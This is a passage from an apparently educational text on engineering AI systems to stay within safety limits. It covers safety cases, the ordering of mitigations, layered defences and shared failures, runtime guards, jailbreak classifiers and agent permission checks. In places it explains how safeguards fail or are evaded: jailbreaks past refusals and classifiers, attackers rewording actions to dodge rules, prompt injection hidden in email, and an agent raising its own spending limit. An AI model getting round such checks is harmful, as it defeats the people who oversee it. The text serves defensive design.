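
The "BIG" in Habli and colleagues' title stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. A balanced argument weighs safety against other values, such as fairness and people's freedom to choose. An integrated argument connects technical claims with the setting in which people use the system, and a grounded one links them to established safety practice, such as hazard analysis. The complete case contains an argument about ethics, one about the whole system, and one about each AI model within it. The model argument has different versions for single-purpose and general-purpose models.

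Their example of integration is a system that recommends treatments for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors may worry that it will recommend a drug that raises blood pressure for a patient whose blood pressure is already high. Engineers can penalise the model for doing this in training, and the safety case should link that penalty to the danger to the patient. Otherwise, somebody might later remove the penalty to improve the model's average score without realising what it was for.

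Safety cases have weaknesses even in older industries. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that preparing a safety case can become a bureaucratic exercise, as a review found after the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006. They also report that critics have found little robust evidence that safety cases are an effective way to regulate.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise the safety cases that researchers have proposed for the most capable AI models. Most of these are meant to justify releasing a finished model. In aviation, a safety case starts with the design and continues until the aircraft goes out of service. Feakins and colleagues argue that an aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and that a test flight without a crash would not be enough to show that it is safe.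 Similarly, finding no dangerous behaviour in tests of a finished AI model is not enough to show that the model is safe.

The rule of three supports their criticism, because a test of practical size can't rule out rare but very serious failures. Their remedy is harder to apply to a language model than to an engine. Engineers can explain what each part of an engine does and how it might break, but AI developers usually can't trace a model's behaviour to a particular decision in training. They can still record what they did to reduce a danger and test whether it worked. For example, a developer might remove detailed information about weapons from the training data, then check whether the finished model lacks that knowledge even when testers switch off its refusals. This would be better evidence than refusals alone, since a jailbreak that gets round refusals still can't extract knowledge the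 model doesn't have.

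## Choosing and layering risk mitigations

If a system fails to stay within its safety limits, its developers can remove the hazard, add protection against it, or tell users how to avoid it. Engineers in older industries try these in that order.

### Why warnings come last

ISO (2025) sets out the order in which designers should reduce risks in a draft of the second edition of ISO 12100, the general standard for designing safe machinery. Designers begin with "inherently safe design", which means changing the machine itself to remove a hazard or make it less dangerous. They might make the gap between two moving parts too narrow for a finger, or limit the force of a moving arm so that it can't injure anyone. If that is impractical or not enough, they add guards and protective devices, such as a gate that stops the machine when someone opens it. They then describe the remaining risks in warnings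 and instructions.

Makers of medical devices follow the same order under another standard, ISO 14971. BSI's *Risk control in the third edition of ISO 14971* gives the example of single-use devices. A manufacturer can print a warning against reuse, but it is safer to build the device so that nobody can use it twice.

The order reflects how each kind of measure fails. A gap designed to be narrow stays narrow whatever the operator does. In an earlier version of the machinery standard, ISO (2003) observed that even well-designed safeguards can fail or be violated, and that people may not follow instructions. A warning works only if the user reads it, understands it and acts on it every time. Under the 2025 draft, designers therefore have to allow for the relatively low reliability of training and protective equipment. They may not rely on training where they could practicably change the design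 or add a guard. They still have to warn users about any risk that remains.

Designers also have to consider why people might defeat a guard. Workers have a motive to do so if the guard slows production, is hard to use or prevents them from doing a task.

### The same order in European law

The EU's AI Act requires this order for "high-risk" AI systems, which include safety components of regulated products and AI for certain listed uses, such as sorting job applications. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 9*, providers must eliminate or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible". Where appropriate, they must add control measures for risks they can't eliminate. They must also give information, and sometimes training, to the organisations that deploy the system. Providers have to consider how their measures interact, and test the system against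 metrics and probability thresholds chosen in advance.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted that July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. One reason was that the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems, on quality management. Machinery will follow a separate law, and the European Commission must add equivalent requirements to it by August 2028.

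If a type of system was on the market before the relevant date, providers can keep selling it without meeting the new duties until they significantly change its design. This spares them from recertifying old products, but it gives them a reason to avoid significant changes, including ones that would make a product safer.

The online shop's agent would probably not count as high-risk. The assistant that advises parents on children's medicine might, if the company sold it as a medical device. But since 2 December 2026, the amended Act has also banned any AI system, high-risk or not, that foreseeably and reproducibly generates child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of people without their consent, unless the provider has adequate safeguards. The amending law lists possible safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its outputs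 and detecting abuse. It does not list warnings to users, which makes sense because the user may be trying to cause the harm.

### Design, protection and information for AI systems

For an AI system, safe design often means leaving out a tool, a source of data or an ability. It can also mean giving a critical step to simpler software.

| Kind of measure | Children's medicine assistant | Online shop's agent |
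|---|---|---|
| Design | Ordinary software calculates the dose from an approved table, so the model never supplies the number | No tools for sending email, browsing the web or running code; refunds go only to the card that paid |
| Protection | Separate software withholds any dose above the maximum for the child's weight | Spending limits; an employee approves each new delivery address |
| Information | A reminder to compare the dose with the packet | Instructions for staff on what the agent can do and when to take over |

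Limits on an agent's actions can prevent harm even when the model doesn't recognise a trick. An agent with no email tool can't email customers' data to a thief. If refunds can only go back to the account owner's card, a thief who gets into the account gains nothing from a false refund.

Training a model to refuse dangerous requests is harder to classify. It changes the model itself, as a design measure does, but a jailbreak can still bring out the dangerous ability, so developers should plan for refusals to fail as they would for a guard. Leaving the dangerous information out of the training data is closer to inherently safe design. But filtering bad content out of huge collections of web pages is very hard or means losing a lot of other data, according to *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024), a catalogue for developers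 of general-purpose AI.

The draft machinery standard ranks safety above a machine's ability to do its job, but some hazards, such as a saw's blade, can't be removed without making the machine useless. An AI agent often has tools it doesn't need, so developers can remove them with little loss of usefulness. A chat assistant's dangerous knowledge overlaps much more with its useful knowledge. For example, a student and a poisoner may need the same chemistry. Developers of general-purpose assistants therefore rely heavily on protective measures, and they usually combine several because any one can fail.

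### The arithmetic of layers

Safety engineers call this combination "defence in depth" and often compare it to slices of Swiss cheese, where an accident happens only if the holes in every slice line up. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommends independent, overlapping layers for general-purpose AI, but says they are unlikely to be enough on their own, partly because the approach focuses on preventing accidents.

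If three layers each miss 10% of harmful requests, and their failures are independent, only 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, get past all three. But if a tenth of each layer's misses are *common-cause failures*, in which one cause defeats all the layers at once, these let 1% of harmful requests through however many layers there are. Each layer also misses 9% for unrelated reasons, which adds about 0.07%. In total, about 1.1% of harmful requests get through, nearly eleven times as many as when all failures are independent.

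In general, if each of $n$ layers misses a share $p$ of harmful requests, and a share $\beta$ of those misses have a common cause, the share that gets through is approximately

$$P = \beta p + \bigl((1-\beta)p\bigr)^n$$

Reliability engineers call $\beta$ the "beta factor". The table shows the result when each layer misses 10%.

| Layers | No shared misses | 1% of misses shared | 10% of misses shared | All misses shared |
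|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.1% | 1.8% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.1% | 10% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 0.11% | 1.0% | 10% |

If the layers share a tenth of their misses, adding a fourth layer makes almost no difference. Cutting that share to 1% would reduce the number of harmful requests that get past three layers by about four fifths.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, apply this reasoning to techniques for keeping highly capable AI from causing catastrophes. Ten independent techniques that each fail 10% of the time would all fail at once only one time in ten billion, but if their failures coincided perfectly, the ten would be no better than one. Dung and Mai compared seven techniques with seven conditions that might defeat them, such as a sudden jump in AI capabilities, and tentatively concluded that many of these conditions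 affect several techniques. Their analysis is theoretical, so it can't provide a value for $\beta$. They recommend often prioritizing a technique that fails in different conditions from the others, even if it is less reliable by itself.

### Why similar safeguards fail together

When one language model checks another, the two are likely to share some causes of failure. A request in a language that neither handles well could get past both, and the same jailbreak might cause the assistant to answer and the checker to approve the answer.

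Software engineers met a similar problem long before language models. They hoped to make programs more reliable by having separate teams write versions from the same specification, so that the others could outvote a faulty one. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts that Knight and Leveson tested this idea and found that the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict, because people with similar training had made similar mistakes on the difficult parts.

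AI-written programs have the same weakness. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 48 programs from five coding agents and again found many shared failures. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* also describes a study by Nogueira and colleagues, which used twelve models and 224 problems. A majority vote among five programs from different models improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently.

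### Evidence on which mitigations work

Much of the early evidence was expert opinion. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) surveyed 76 experts about the effect of 27 measures on four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, threats to public health and safety such as biological weapons, and discrimination.

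| Measure | Experts who agreed it would be effective, across the four risks |
|---|---|
| Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% |
| Assessing risks before release | 70–86% |
| Independent audits before release | 62–87% |
| Filtering inputs and outputs | 51–84% |

The three measures at the top of the table find problems rather than block them, so they can't replace a filter or a spending limit, and they help only if somebody acts on what they find. The researchers told the experts to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a capable regulator supervised them, so the answers are about ideal versions of the measures. Only a quarter of the 303 experts invited took part, and about six of the 76 worked in industry, where people would know more about what goes wrong in practice.

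Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how well safeguards for agents work together. The study used 1,119 written examples of actions an agent might propose, such as deleting a database, and labelled 560 of them as actions to block. The safeguards were a set of 174 rules that matched patterns in the text and four language models acting as judges.

The rules missed 13.4% of the dangerous actions and one of the judges missed 10.5%. If their failures were independent, about 1.4% of the dangerous actions would get past both, and 1.3% did. Two judges that each missed 10.5% would together miss 1.1% if their failures were independent, but 5.2% got past both, nearly five times as many.

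Yang expresses this as the number of independent layers that would give the same result. If $P$ is the share that every layer misses, and $g$ is the geometric mean of the layers' own miss rates, the number is

$$n = \frac{\ln P}{\ln g}$$

For the two judges, this gives ln 0.052 / ln 0.105, or about 1.3 layers. The rules and one judge give about 2.1 layers. Judges from different companies also tended to miss the same actions, so buying the second judge from another company does not solve the problem of overlapping misses.

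A safeguard's own accuracy was a poor guide to how much it added to other safeguards. An extra pack of cloud computing rules reduced the rule set's misses by a fifth, but any three of the judges would already have stopped every additional action it caught. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86% of dangerous actions by itself, yet it caught two or three that a group of three judges had let through. That count treats a referral to a human reviewer as a miss. Counting referrals as successes reversed several of the study's conclusions, so a company has to know whether anyone will be available to review them.

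The rules did well in the study, but their developers had tuned them on some of the test cases. On cases from an unfamiliar area, the rules missed 53% of the dangerous actions. The study also didn't include anyone trying to get past the safeguards. An attacker who knows the rules can word an action so that none of them matches, then focus on getting it past the judge.

It is also unclear why similar safeguards fail together. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) examined several jailbreak defences built around the same model. Its authors expected the shared model to explain the shared failures, but 71% of the association between failures came from some harmful behaviours being easier than others to elicit from the undefended model. The rest was no larger than the variation between repeated attacks. In Yang's data, difficulty accounted for 32% to 62% of the link between judges, depending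 on how Yang measured it.

If hard cases are the main cause, a judge with a different design may get them wrong too. A safeguard that doesn't have to interpret the request, such as the shop's spending limit, seems more promising.

### Costs and side effects

Adding layers of protection reduces missed dangers but increases false alarms, because any one layer can stop a legitimate request. The *availability cost* is the share of cases in which protection stops a system that would have been right. If three filters each wrongly stop 2% of legitimate requests, and their mistakes are independent, together they stop 5.9%.

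When harmful requests are rare, layered filters can stop far more legitimate requests than harmful ones. Suppose that 1,000 of a million requests are harmful, and that each of the three filters independently misses 10% of them. Together, the filters would let through one harmful request and wrongly stop about 59,000 legitimate ones. This may be worthwhile for requests about biological weapons, but it would make a homework assistant frustrating to use. Developers can stop fewer legitimate requests by using the strictest filters only on the most dangerous subjects.

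People also work around protections that get in their way. A customer whom the shop's agent keeps refusing may try a less careful chatbot. An employee who has to approve 500 address changes a day, almost all of them honest, may start approving them without looking, and the approval step would then stop very few thieves.

Protection can also make people take more risks. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American drivers had responded to compulsory safety equipment by driving more dangerously, enough to cancel out its benefit. Later studies have mostly found a smaller effect, but even a partial effect could matter for an AI assistant whose users are one of its layers of protection.

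The fault tree for the medicine assistant shows how. With the invented rates used earlier, one conversation in 5,000 would end in an overdose without dose-checking software, and one in 50,000 with it. These figures assume that four parents in five notice a wrong dose. If the company labels each answer "safety checked" and parents stop looking at the packet, the rate with the software rises to one in 10,000. The software then halves overdoses instead of cutting them by nine tenths. The company could avoid some of this loss by keeping the check and dropping the label.

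### Assessing the risk again after each change

Gipiškis and colleagues note that some risk management measures are themselves sources of risk. For example, a developer who removes information about poisons from a model's training data might leave it unable to recognise that a child who has swallowed some tablets needs urgent help. Keeping records of conversations helps a company find dangerous answers but also creates a store of private medical details that someone could steal.

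Designers who follow the draft machinery standard check for new or increased risks whenever they apply a measure. BSI describes a similar process for medical devices. The manufacturer confirms that each measure is in place and works, then estimates the residual risk again and compares it with the original criteria.

In the earlier example, the medicine assistant caused about 12 overdoses a day, against a budget of ten, when its checking software made some of the same mistakes as the model. Suppose the company adds a stricter filter, which reduces the 12 to three but also refuses legitimate questions from 2,000 parents a day. If one in 100 of those parents guesses the dose and gives too much, the refusals cause 20 overdoses a day. That brings the total to 23, almost twice the number before the filter.

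A test that counted only wrong answers would have shown a large improvement. The company might do better to show those 2,000 parents the official dosing table instead of refusing. If one in 1,000 misreads it, that adds two overdoses, bringing the total to five, which is within the budget.

ISO 14971 allows a manufacturer to examine whether a device's benefits outweigh its residual risk when that risk is still too high and no further measure is practicable. If the benefits do not outweigh the risk, the manufacturer has to change the device, restrict its intended use or abandon it. The medicine assistant's developers might restrict its use by excluding questions about newborn babies. They would then have to estimate what parents of newborns do when the assistant does not answer them.

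## Enforcing limits automatically while the system runs

Testing before release can rarely show that a complex AI system will always stay within its limits, so engineers often add a guard, a component separate from the AI model that can block or replace the model's output or action. The guard can be much simpler than the model because it doesn't have to do the model's job. For example, a guard that keeps a delivery drone inside permitted airspace needs the drone's position and the airspace boundary, but it doesn't need to plan a route.

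### A simple controller behind a complex one

The best-known design for a guard is Simplex. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace the name to a 1998 paper by Seto and colleagues. The computer scientist Lui Sha developed the idea in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) and illustrated it with sorting. Suppose programmers have proved that a slow, simple sorting program is correct, but can't prove this for a fast, complicated one. They can run the fast program, check its result, and use the slow program if the result is wrong or late. The combination is always correct and usually fast. Crenshaw (2008), whose doctoral committee Sha chaired, describes Simplex as a way to keep the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another.

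Sha also compared this with building several different versions of a program. Foo writes in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides on the paper, that splitting a budget among several versions can make a system either more or less reliable. Having one simple, dependable component that can perform the critical functions matters more.

A sorting program's mistakes can be corrected afterwards, but a car's often can't, so a vehicle's guard has to look ahead. It repeats these steps many times a second:

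1. The complex controller proposes an action.
2. A monitor predicts where that action would lead, and whether a trusted backup controller could still keep the vehicle within its limits from there.
3. If it could, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the backup takes over.

The second step is necessary because a system can be within its limits but already unable to avoid breaking them. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving towards it at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash. As with the trip settings described earlier, the guard has to act while the car can still brake in time.

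Engineers can calculate the safe states in advance or have the guard simulate the backup manoeuvre as the system runs. Calculating them in advance leaves less work for the onboard computer, but quickly becomes impractical for complicated systems. Simulation works better in changing surroundings, though its predictions become less accurate the further ahead they extend.

Aviation engineers call this general approach *runtime assurance*. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) offers it as an alternative to assuring a complex function at design time, which may be impossible for a neural network. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, a draft of that standard requires the guard's parts to meet the level of assurance that the complex function would otherwise have needed. It also requires a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function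 that can keep the aircraft safe at every point where the complex function operates. If either is missing, the designers have to add it or forbid operation at that point.

The guard does not rely on how the complex controller works, so developers can replace an AI model without verifying the guard again, which can make updates much easier. But the guarantee depends on a mathematical model of the vehicle. Hobbs and colleagues warn that the guarantee no longer holds if the real vehicle differs significantly from that model, for example because its brakes have worn down.

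### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 fighter over Arizona passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. Hobbs and colleagues recount that the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while an instructor in another aircraft shouted at the student to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then levelled the wings and pulled the aircraft up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

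Auto GCAS is one of the clearest successes of runtime assurance. It repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it started to recover, and compares that path with a stored terrain map. If the path would come too close to the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g. The untrusted "complex controller" here is the human pilot. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) points out that the system contains no machine learning.

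The US Air Force introduced Auto GCAS on F-16s in 2014. The 2023 paper credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. The head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division said it had saved at least that many when he announced in December 2026 that Israel would fit the system to its own F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). The US Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* attributes 75% of F-16 deaths to pilots flying working aircraft into the ground, and estimates that the system can prevent 98% of these. Lockheed Martin and the laboratory helped to develop the system, so they have an interest in its reputation. Still, a pilot unconscious in a steep dive would probably have died without it, so the saves are good evidence that it works.

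The developers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions because pilots can switch the system off. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to do so. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles and started an aggressive recovery when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. The developers decided from the results that a recovery would not be a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment, so the system acts later than an alert pilot would.

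Auto GCAS needs accurate data on where the aircraft is, how it can manoeuvre, and where the ground is. If its navigation data were badly wrong, it could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it towards the ground. The designers therefore had it check the systems it relies on and stay inactive if one has failed. This avoids a dangerous manoeuvre but leaves the pilot without protection. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that before an F-16 crash in South Korea, a partial electrical failure disabled the aircraft's inertial navigation and Auto GCAS in under 30 seconds, and the pilot lost important flight instruments at almost the same time.

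### Control barrier functions

A guard that switches abruptly between controllers can be uncomfortable for passengers and hard on machinery. A *control barrier function* allows gentler corrections. Engineers choose a function $h$ that is zero or more when the system is safe and negative when it isn't. The guard permits only actions that satisfy

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\gamma h$$

where $\gamma$ is a positive constant. The smaller $h$ becomes, the more slowly it may fall, and when it reaches zero it may not fall at all.

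Suppose a robot must stay at least 1 metre from a wall. If $d$ is its distance from the wall, then $h = d - 1$. When the robot approaches at speed $v$, $h$ falls at the same rate, so the condition becomes $v \le \gamma(d-1)$. At 5 metres, with $\gamma = 0.5$ per second, the robot may approach at up to $0.5 \times 4 = 2$ metres per second.

| Distance from the wall | $h$ | Highest speed towards the wall |
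|---|---|---|
| 9 m | 8 m | 4 m/s |
| 5 m | 4 m | 2 m/s |
| 3 m | 2 m | 1 m/s |
| 2 m | 1 m | 0.5 m/s |
| 1 m | 0 m | 0 m/s |

If the robot's AI planner requests 1 metre per second when the robot is 5 metres from the wall, the guard does nothing. If it requests 3 metres per second, the guard reduces the speed to 2, the closest permitted value. Even at the highest permitted speed, $h$ shrinks as $4e^{-0.5t}$, so the robot is about 2.5 metres from the wall after two seconds and never reaches the 1-metre limit.

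The robot also has to be able to slow down as quickly as the condition requires, which at 5 metres means braking at 1 m/s². If the engineers set $\gamma$ to 2 so that the robot could work faster, the condition would allow 8 metres per second at the same distance, but the robot would have to brake at 16 m/s². That is more than ordinary tyres can provide, so the condition would permit speeds from which the robot could not stop in time.

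The guard also needs an accurate distance. If the sensor overstates the distance by half a metre, the robot can come within half a metre of the wall while the guard calculates that it is still safe. The calculation above also assumes that the obstacle stays still. If a person walks towards the robot at 1 metre per second, the robot's speed limit at 5 metres falls from 2 metres per second to 1. Once the person is closer than 3 metres, the robot has to back away. A guard that assumes the person is stationary would let the robot keep moving forward.

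Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a guard based on this theory on a modified F-16. It predicts what would happen if the aircraft began a level 180-degree turn, and calculates the smallest safety margin, $h$, along that path. It then blends the pilot's command with the backup command:

$$u = (1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{pilot}} + \lambda\,u_{\text{backup}}, \qquad \lambda = e^{-\beta \max(0,\,h)}$$

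Far from any limit, $\lambda$ is close to zero and the pilot has full control. As the margin shrinks, the backup gains influence, and it takes over completely when the margin reaches zero. The constant $\beta$ sets how close to the limit this shift happens.

In 14 tests over five flights in September 2024, a pilot deliberately tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force. The guard kept the aircraft within the altitude and position limits. The researchers report complete success, but the measured g-force sometimes exceeded its limit by a fraction of a g, because the guard capped the commanded g-force and its simplified model didn't account for the aircraft overshooting a command. A safety margin or a better model could fix this. The aircraft also bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing towards the minimum altitude, because the researchers had chosen to leave the pilot partly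 in control.

The overshoots were small, but they show how a mathematical guarantee can fail in a real aircraft. The tests used a human pilot, so they are only indirect evidence that the guard would work with an AI pilot, which might issue commands no human would. Singletary heads a company that is turning this kind of research into products.

### Shielding for learned policies

Control barrier functions suit quantities that change smoothly, such as distance. For systems that move between distinct states, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2018) proposed shielding. It guards a *policy*, the rule a system learns by trial and error for choosing an action in each state.

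Before the system runs, software searches a simplified model of the world for states from which the system can always follow the safety rule. It begins with every state that doesn't break the rule. It then removes any state in which every available action could lead out of the set, and repeats this until no such state remains. While the system runs, the shield allows only actions that are certain to keep the system within the remaining states.

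One of their examples is a 100-litre hot-water tank that must never overflow or run dry. Customers draw up to 1 litre a second, and an open valve adds between 1 and 2 litres a second. To protect the valve from wear, the controller must leave it open or closed for at least three seconds after each change. Opening the valve could add up to 6 litres before the controller can close it again, so the shield blocks this when the tank holds more than 94 litres. After the valve closes, customers could draw up to 3 litres before it can reopen, so the shield blocks closing it when the tank holds 3 litres or less. At other levels, the policy is free to learn when heating water is cheapest.

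A shield can give the policy a list of permitted actions or replace a forbidden action after the policy has chosen it. It can also work during training, when a system that learns by trial and error would otherwise try dangerous actions.

The simplified model has to include everything that could break the rule. If customers can actually draw 2 litres a second, the tank could lose 6 litres while the valve is closed, but the shield would still allow the controller to close it with only 4 litres left. Larger models are also difficult to search, because 20 yes-or-no facts about the world produce about a million possible states, and 40 produce about a trillion. A conversation has too many possible states to list in this way.

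### When the guard relies on machine perception

A guard can apply a correct rule and still allow a dangerous action if its information about the surroundings is wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, distinguish a system's information about what is around it from its information about how those things behave. Engineers can usually write down the second kind, such as how quickly a car can brake on a dry road. But a self-driving car often relies on a neural network to locate pedestrians. If the network misses someone and the guard uses the same information, the guard will allow the car to drive at them.

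They illustrate the danger with the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona in 2018. The car's sensors first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the crash. Over the next few seconds, the software switched between classifying the pedestrian as a vehicle, an unspecified object and a bicycle. As a result, it never correctly predicted the pedestrian's path, so a guard that relied on that prediction would have had nothing useful to check.

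The most dependable remedy is a guard that doesn't use machine learning. Conventional navigation can keep a drone inside a boundary, and a simple radar can trigger emergency braking in a car. Designers can sometimes change the task so that such a guard is enough. For example, a driverless shuttle on its own fenced track has much less to recognise than one in city traffic. On ordinary roads, though, emergency braking prevents only some kinds of accident, and it can be abrupt or unnecessary.

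Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adding a separate, more cautious AI system between the main one and the conventional backup. The main system has to identify an object, for example as a cyclist or a parked car, to predict how it will move. The cautious system could treat every object as unidentified and keep well away from it. Suppose the main system identifies something ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The backup, which can't identify the object, would brake hard at the last moment. The cautious system could change lanes earlier, so the backup would rarely have to act.

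The two AI systems may still fail on the same difficult scenes, as similar safeguards often do, so Bloomfield and Rushby don't rely on them for strong assurance. They compare eight designs, and the four they consider assurable all include a conventional backup. The most elaborate has several backups, each for a narrow set of conditions that they call a "micro-ODD". A radar with emergency braking might protect the car in slow traffic, while a system that looks further ahead and controls speed would protect it on a motorway. Another component has to recognise which conditions apply, and it also needs strong assurance because choosing the wrong backup could be as bad as having none.

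They also describe a way to improve perception itself. The software predicts what its sensors should detect next and treats a large error as a warning. If a car ahead suddenly vanishes, the software might infer that the car is hidden behind a white lorry it has failed to see against the clouds, and slow down.

The argument is convincing for machines with a simple physical safeguard, such as brakes. It is harder to apply to a chat assistant, because a safeguard would have to interpret language to detect harmful answers.

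### Classifiers around language models

Developers usually guard a chat assistant with one or more classifiers. An input classifier scores the user's request, and an output classifier scores the answer. Either can stop the exchange if its score passes a cut-off. An output classifier has to work while the assistant is still writing, because a user who has already read a dangerous instruction can keep it. Developers can have it score the text as it appears or hold back each passage until the classifier has cleared it.

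For *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic wrote a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, mainly about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and used language models to turn it into thousands of examples for training classifiers. In a test with 10,000 artificial jailbreak attempts against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the classifiers reduced the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. With the classifiers, the assistant refused an additional 0.38% of ordinary traffic and needed 23.7% more computing power.

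If the same 0.38% rate held for an assistant with 100 million conversations a day, there would be 380,000 extra refusals daily. The reliability of the 4.4% figure also depends on the quality of the artificial attempts used to measure it. In a public challenge in February 2025, four of 339 participants got past all eight levels of a demonstration system. An unguarded model would have done much worse, but the result also shows that determined people can find failures that an automated test misses.

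Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reduced both drawbacks in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Their output check reads the answer together with the request, because some answers look harmless out of context. A first check, which needs little computing, examines the numerical signals inside the assistant's own model and sends only exchanges that look suspicious to a stronger classifier. The system refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic and used one fortieth of the computing needed to run their full exchange classifier every time.

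Suppose, for illustration, that the lightweight check flags 5% of harmless exchanges and 98% of harmful ones. The stronger classifier then blocks 1% of the harmless exchanges it receives and 95% of the harmful ones.

| | Harmless exchanges blocked | Harmful exchanges missed |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger classifier on everything | 1% | 5% |
| Cheap check first | 0.05% | 6.9% |

This arrangement blocks an exchange only if both checks flag it, whereas in a series of filters any one of them can block a request. False alarms therefore become much rarer, but a harmful exchange gets through if either check misses it. Developers need to make the first check very sensitive, because the stronger classifier never receives the exchanges that the first check fails to flag.

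A classifier needs examples that represent the harms it will encounter. It is most likely to fail on new subjects, unusual languages and requests whose danger depends on facts outside the conversation. In Bloomfield and Rushby's terms, it is a guard that uses machine perception and has no conventional backup. A check that reads the assistant's internal signals depends even more on the model it guards. If the model doesn't represent a request as dangerous, the check may have nothing to detect.

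Published error rates also apply only to the harms the developers chose. A classifier that recognises weapons instructions very well may be useless for a parent asking about children's medicine. The developers of an assistant that answers such questions would need to train and test a separate classifier, or rely on the dose-checking software described earlier.

### Permission checks on agents' actions

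Guards for software agents have an advantage over guards for chat assistants. To act, an agent has to send a structured request to a tool, such as "refund $45 on order 1182". Ordinary software can inspect this request before it reaches the payment system, without interpreting the conversation that led to it.

For the online shop's agent, the software could check that the order belongs to the signed-in customer, that the refund is no more than the customer paid, and that it stays within the limits for that customer and for the day. It then allows the refund, refuses it or sends it to an employee. It has to reserve the money for each approved refund before checking the next request. Otherwise, if a customer has already received $60 of a $100 monthly allowance, two simultaneous requests for $40 could both pass the check and take the total to $140.

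*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduces a language for writing rules that enforce limits on AI agents as they run. Each rule specifies which event triggers it, which conditions to check, and what to do if they are met, such as stopping the action or asking the user. In tests of agents that run code, the researchers' rules prevented more than 90% of unsafe actions and added only milliseconds of delay. The researchers also had a language model write rules for household robots. About 96% of the actions those rules flagged were risky, but the rules caught only 71% of the risky actions. Automatically written rules may therefore be a useful first draft, but people still need to look for risks the rules miss.

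Checking one action at a time can miss why an agent is taking it. Suppose a user asks an agent to send a document to a colleague, but an email in the inbox contains hidden instructions to send it to a stranger. Sending documents is permitted, so the action may look normal. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, a system that addresses this problem. One language model writes a plan using only the user's request. Another model, which has no tools, extracts information from emails and web pages. Conventional software carries out the plan, records where each piece of information came from, and checks this against the rules before every action. Text in an email can supply a value, such as a date, but can't add a step to the plan.

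CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a set of tests involving email, banking and travel, with its security guarantees in force, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Losing seven percentage points seems acceptable for an agent that handles money or private documents. The guarantees still depend on somebody writing suitable rules, and they don't prevent a dishonest email from supplying a false value. If an invoice lists the wrong amount, the agent may follow the correct plan and pay it.

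Rules work best when they list what is allowed. The rules in Yang's study, described earlier, listed dangerous patterns instead and missed more than half of the dangerous actions in an unfamiliar area. A list of permitted actions blocks anything its writers didn't foresee, including harmless requests, so its failures are mostly inconvenient rather than dangerous.

Even a good list of permitted tools protects very little if one of them is too general. An agent that may run any program can delete files, send messages and change settings through a single tool, and the software that checks its requests would have to work out what each program does. Developers can give it narrow tools instead, such as one that only looks up orders. If the agent needs to run programs, developers can have it do so on an isolated computer with no access to customer data or the payment system. They should also deny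 it access to the permission rules and the account that can change them, so that it can't, for example, raise its own spending limit.

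## Detecting that a system is leaving its limits

A guard can enforce a limit only if something detects that the system is near it. A distance sensor is enough for a robot that must stay a metre from a wall. But no instrument on an aircraft measures whether a neural network has found the runway, and no sensor measures whether a chat assistant has given dangerous advice. Engineers have to infer such failures from other signs. To do this they use monitors, which are components that track a system's inputs, outputs or surroundings and signal when a limit is near or has been passed.

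### Three kinds of monitor

Dario and colleagues sort the monitors for machine learning into three kinds, which separate research communities developed with little contact.

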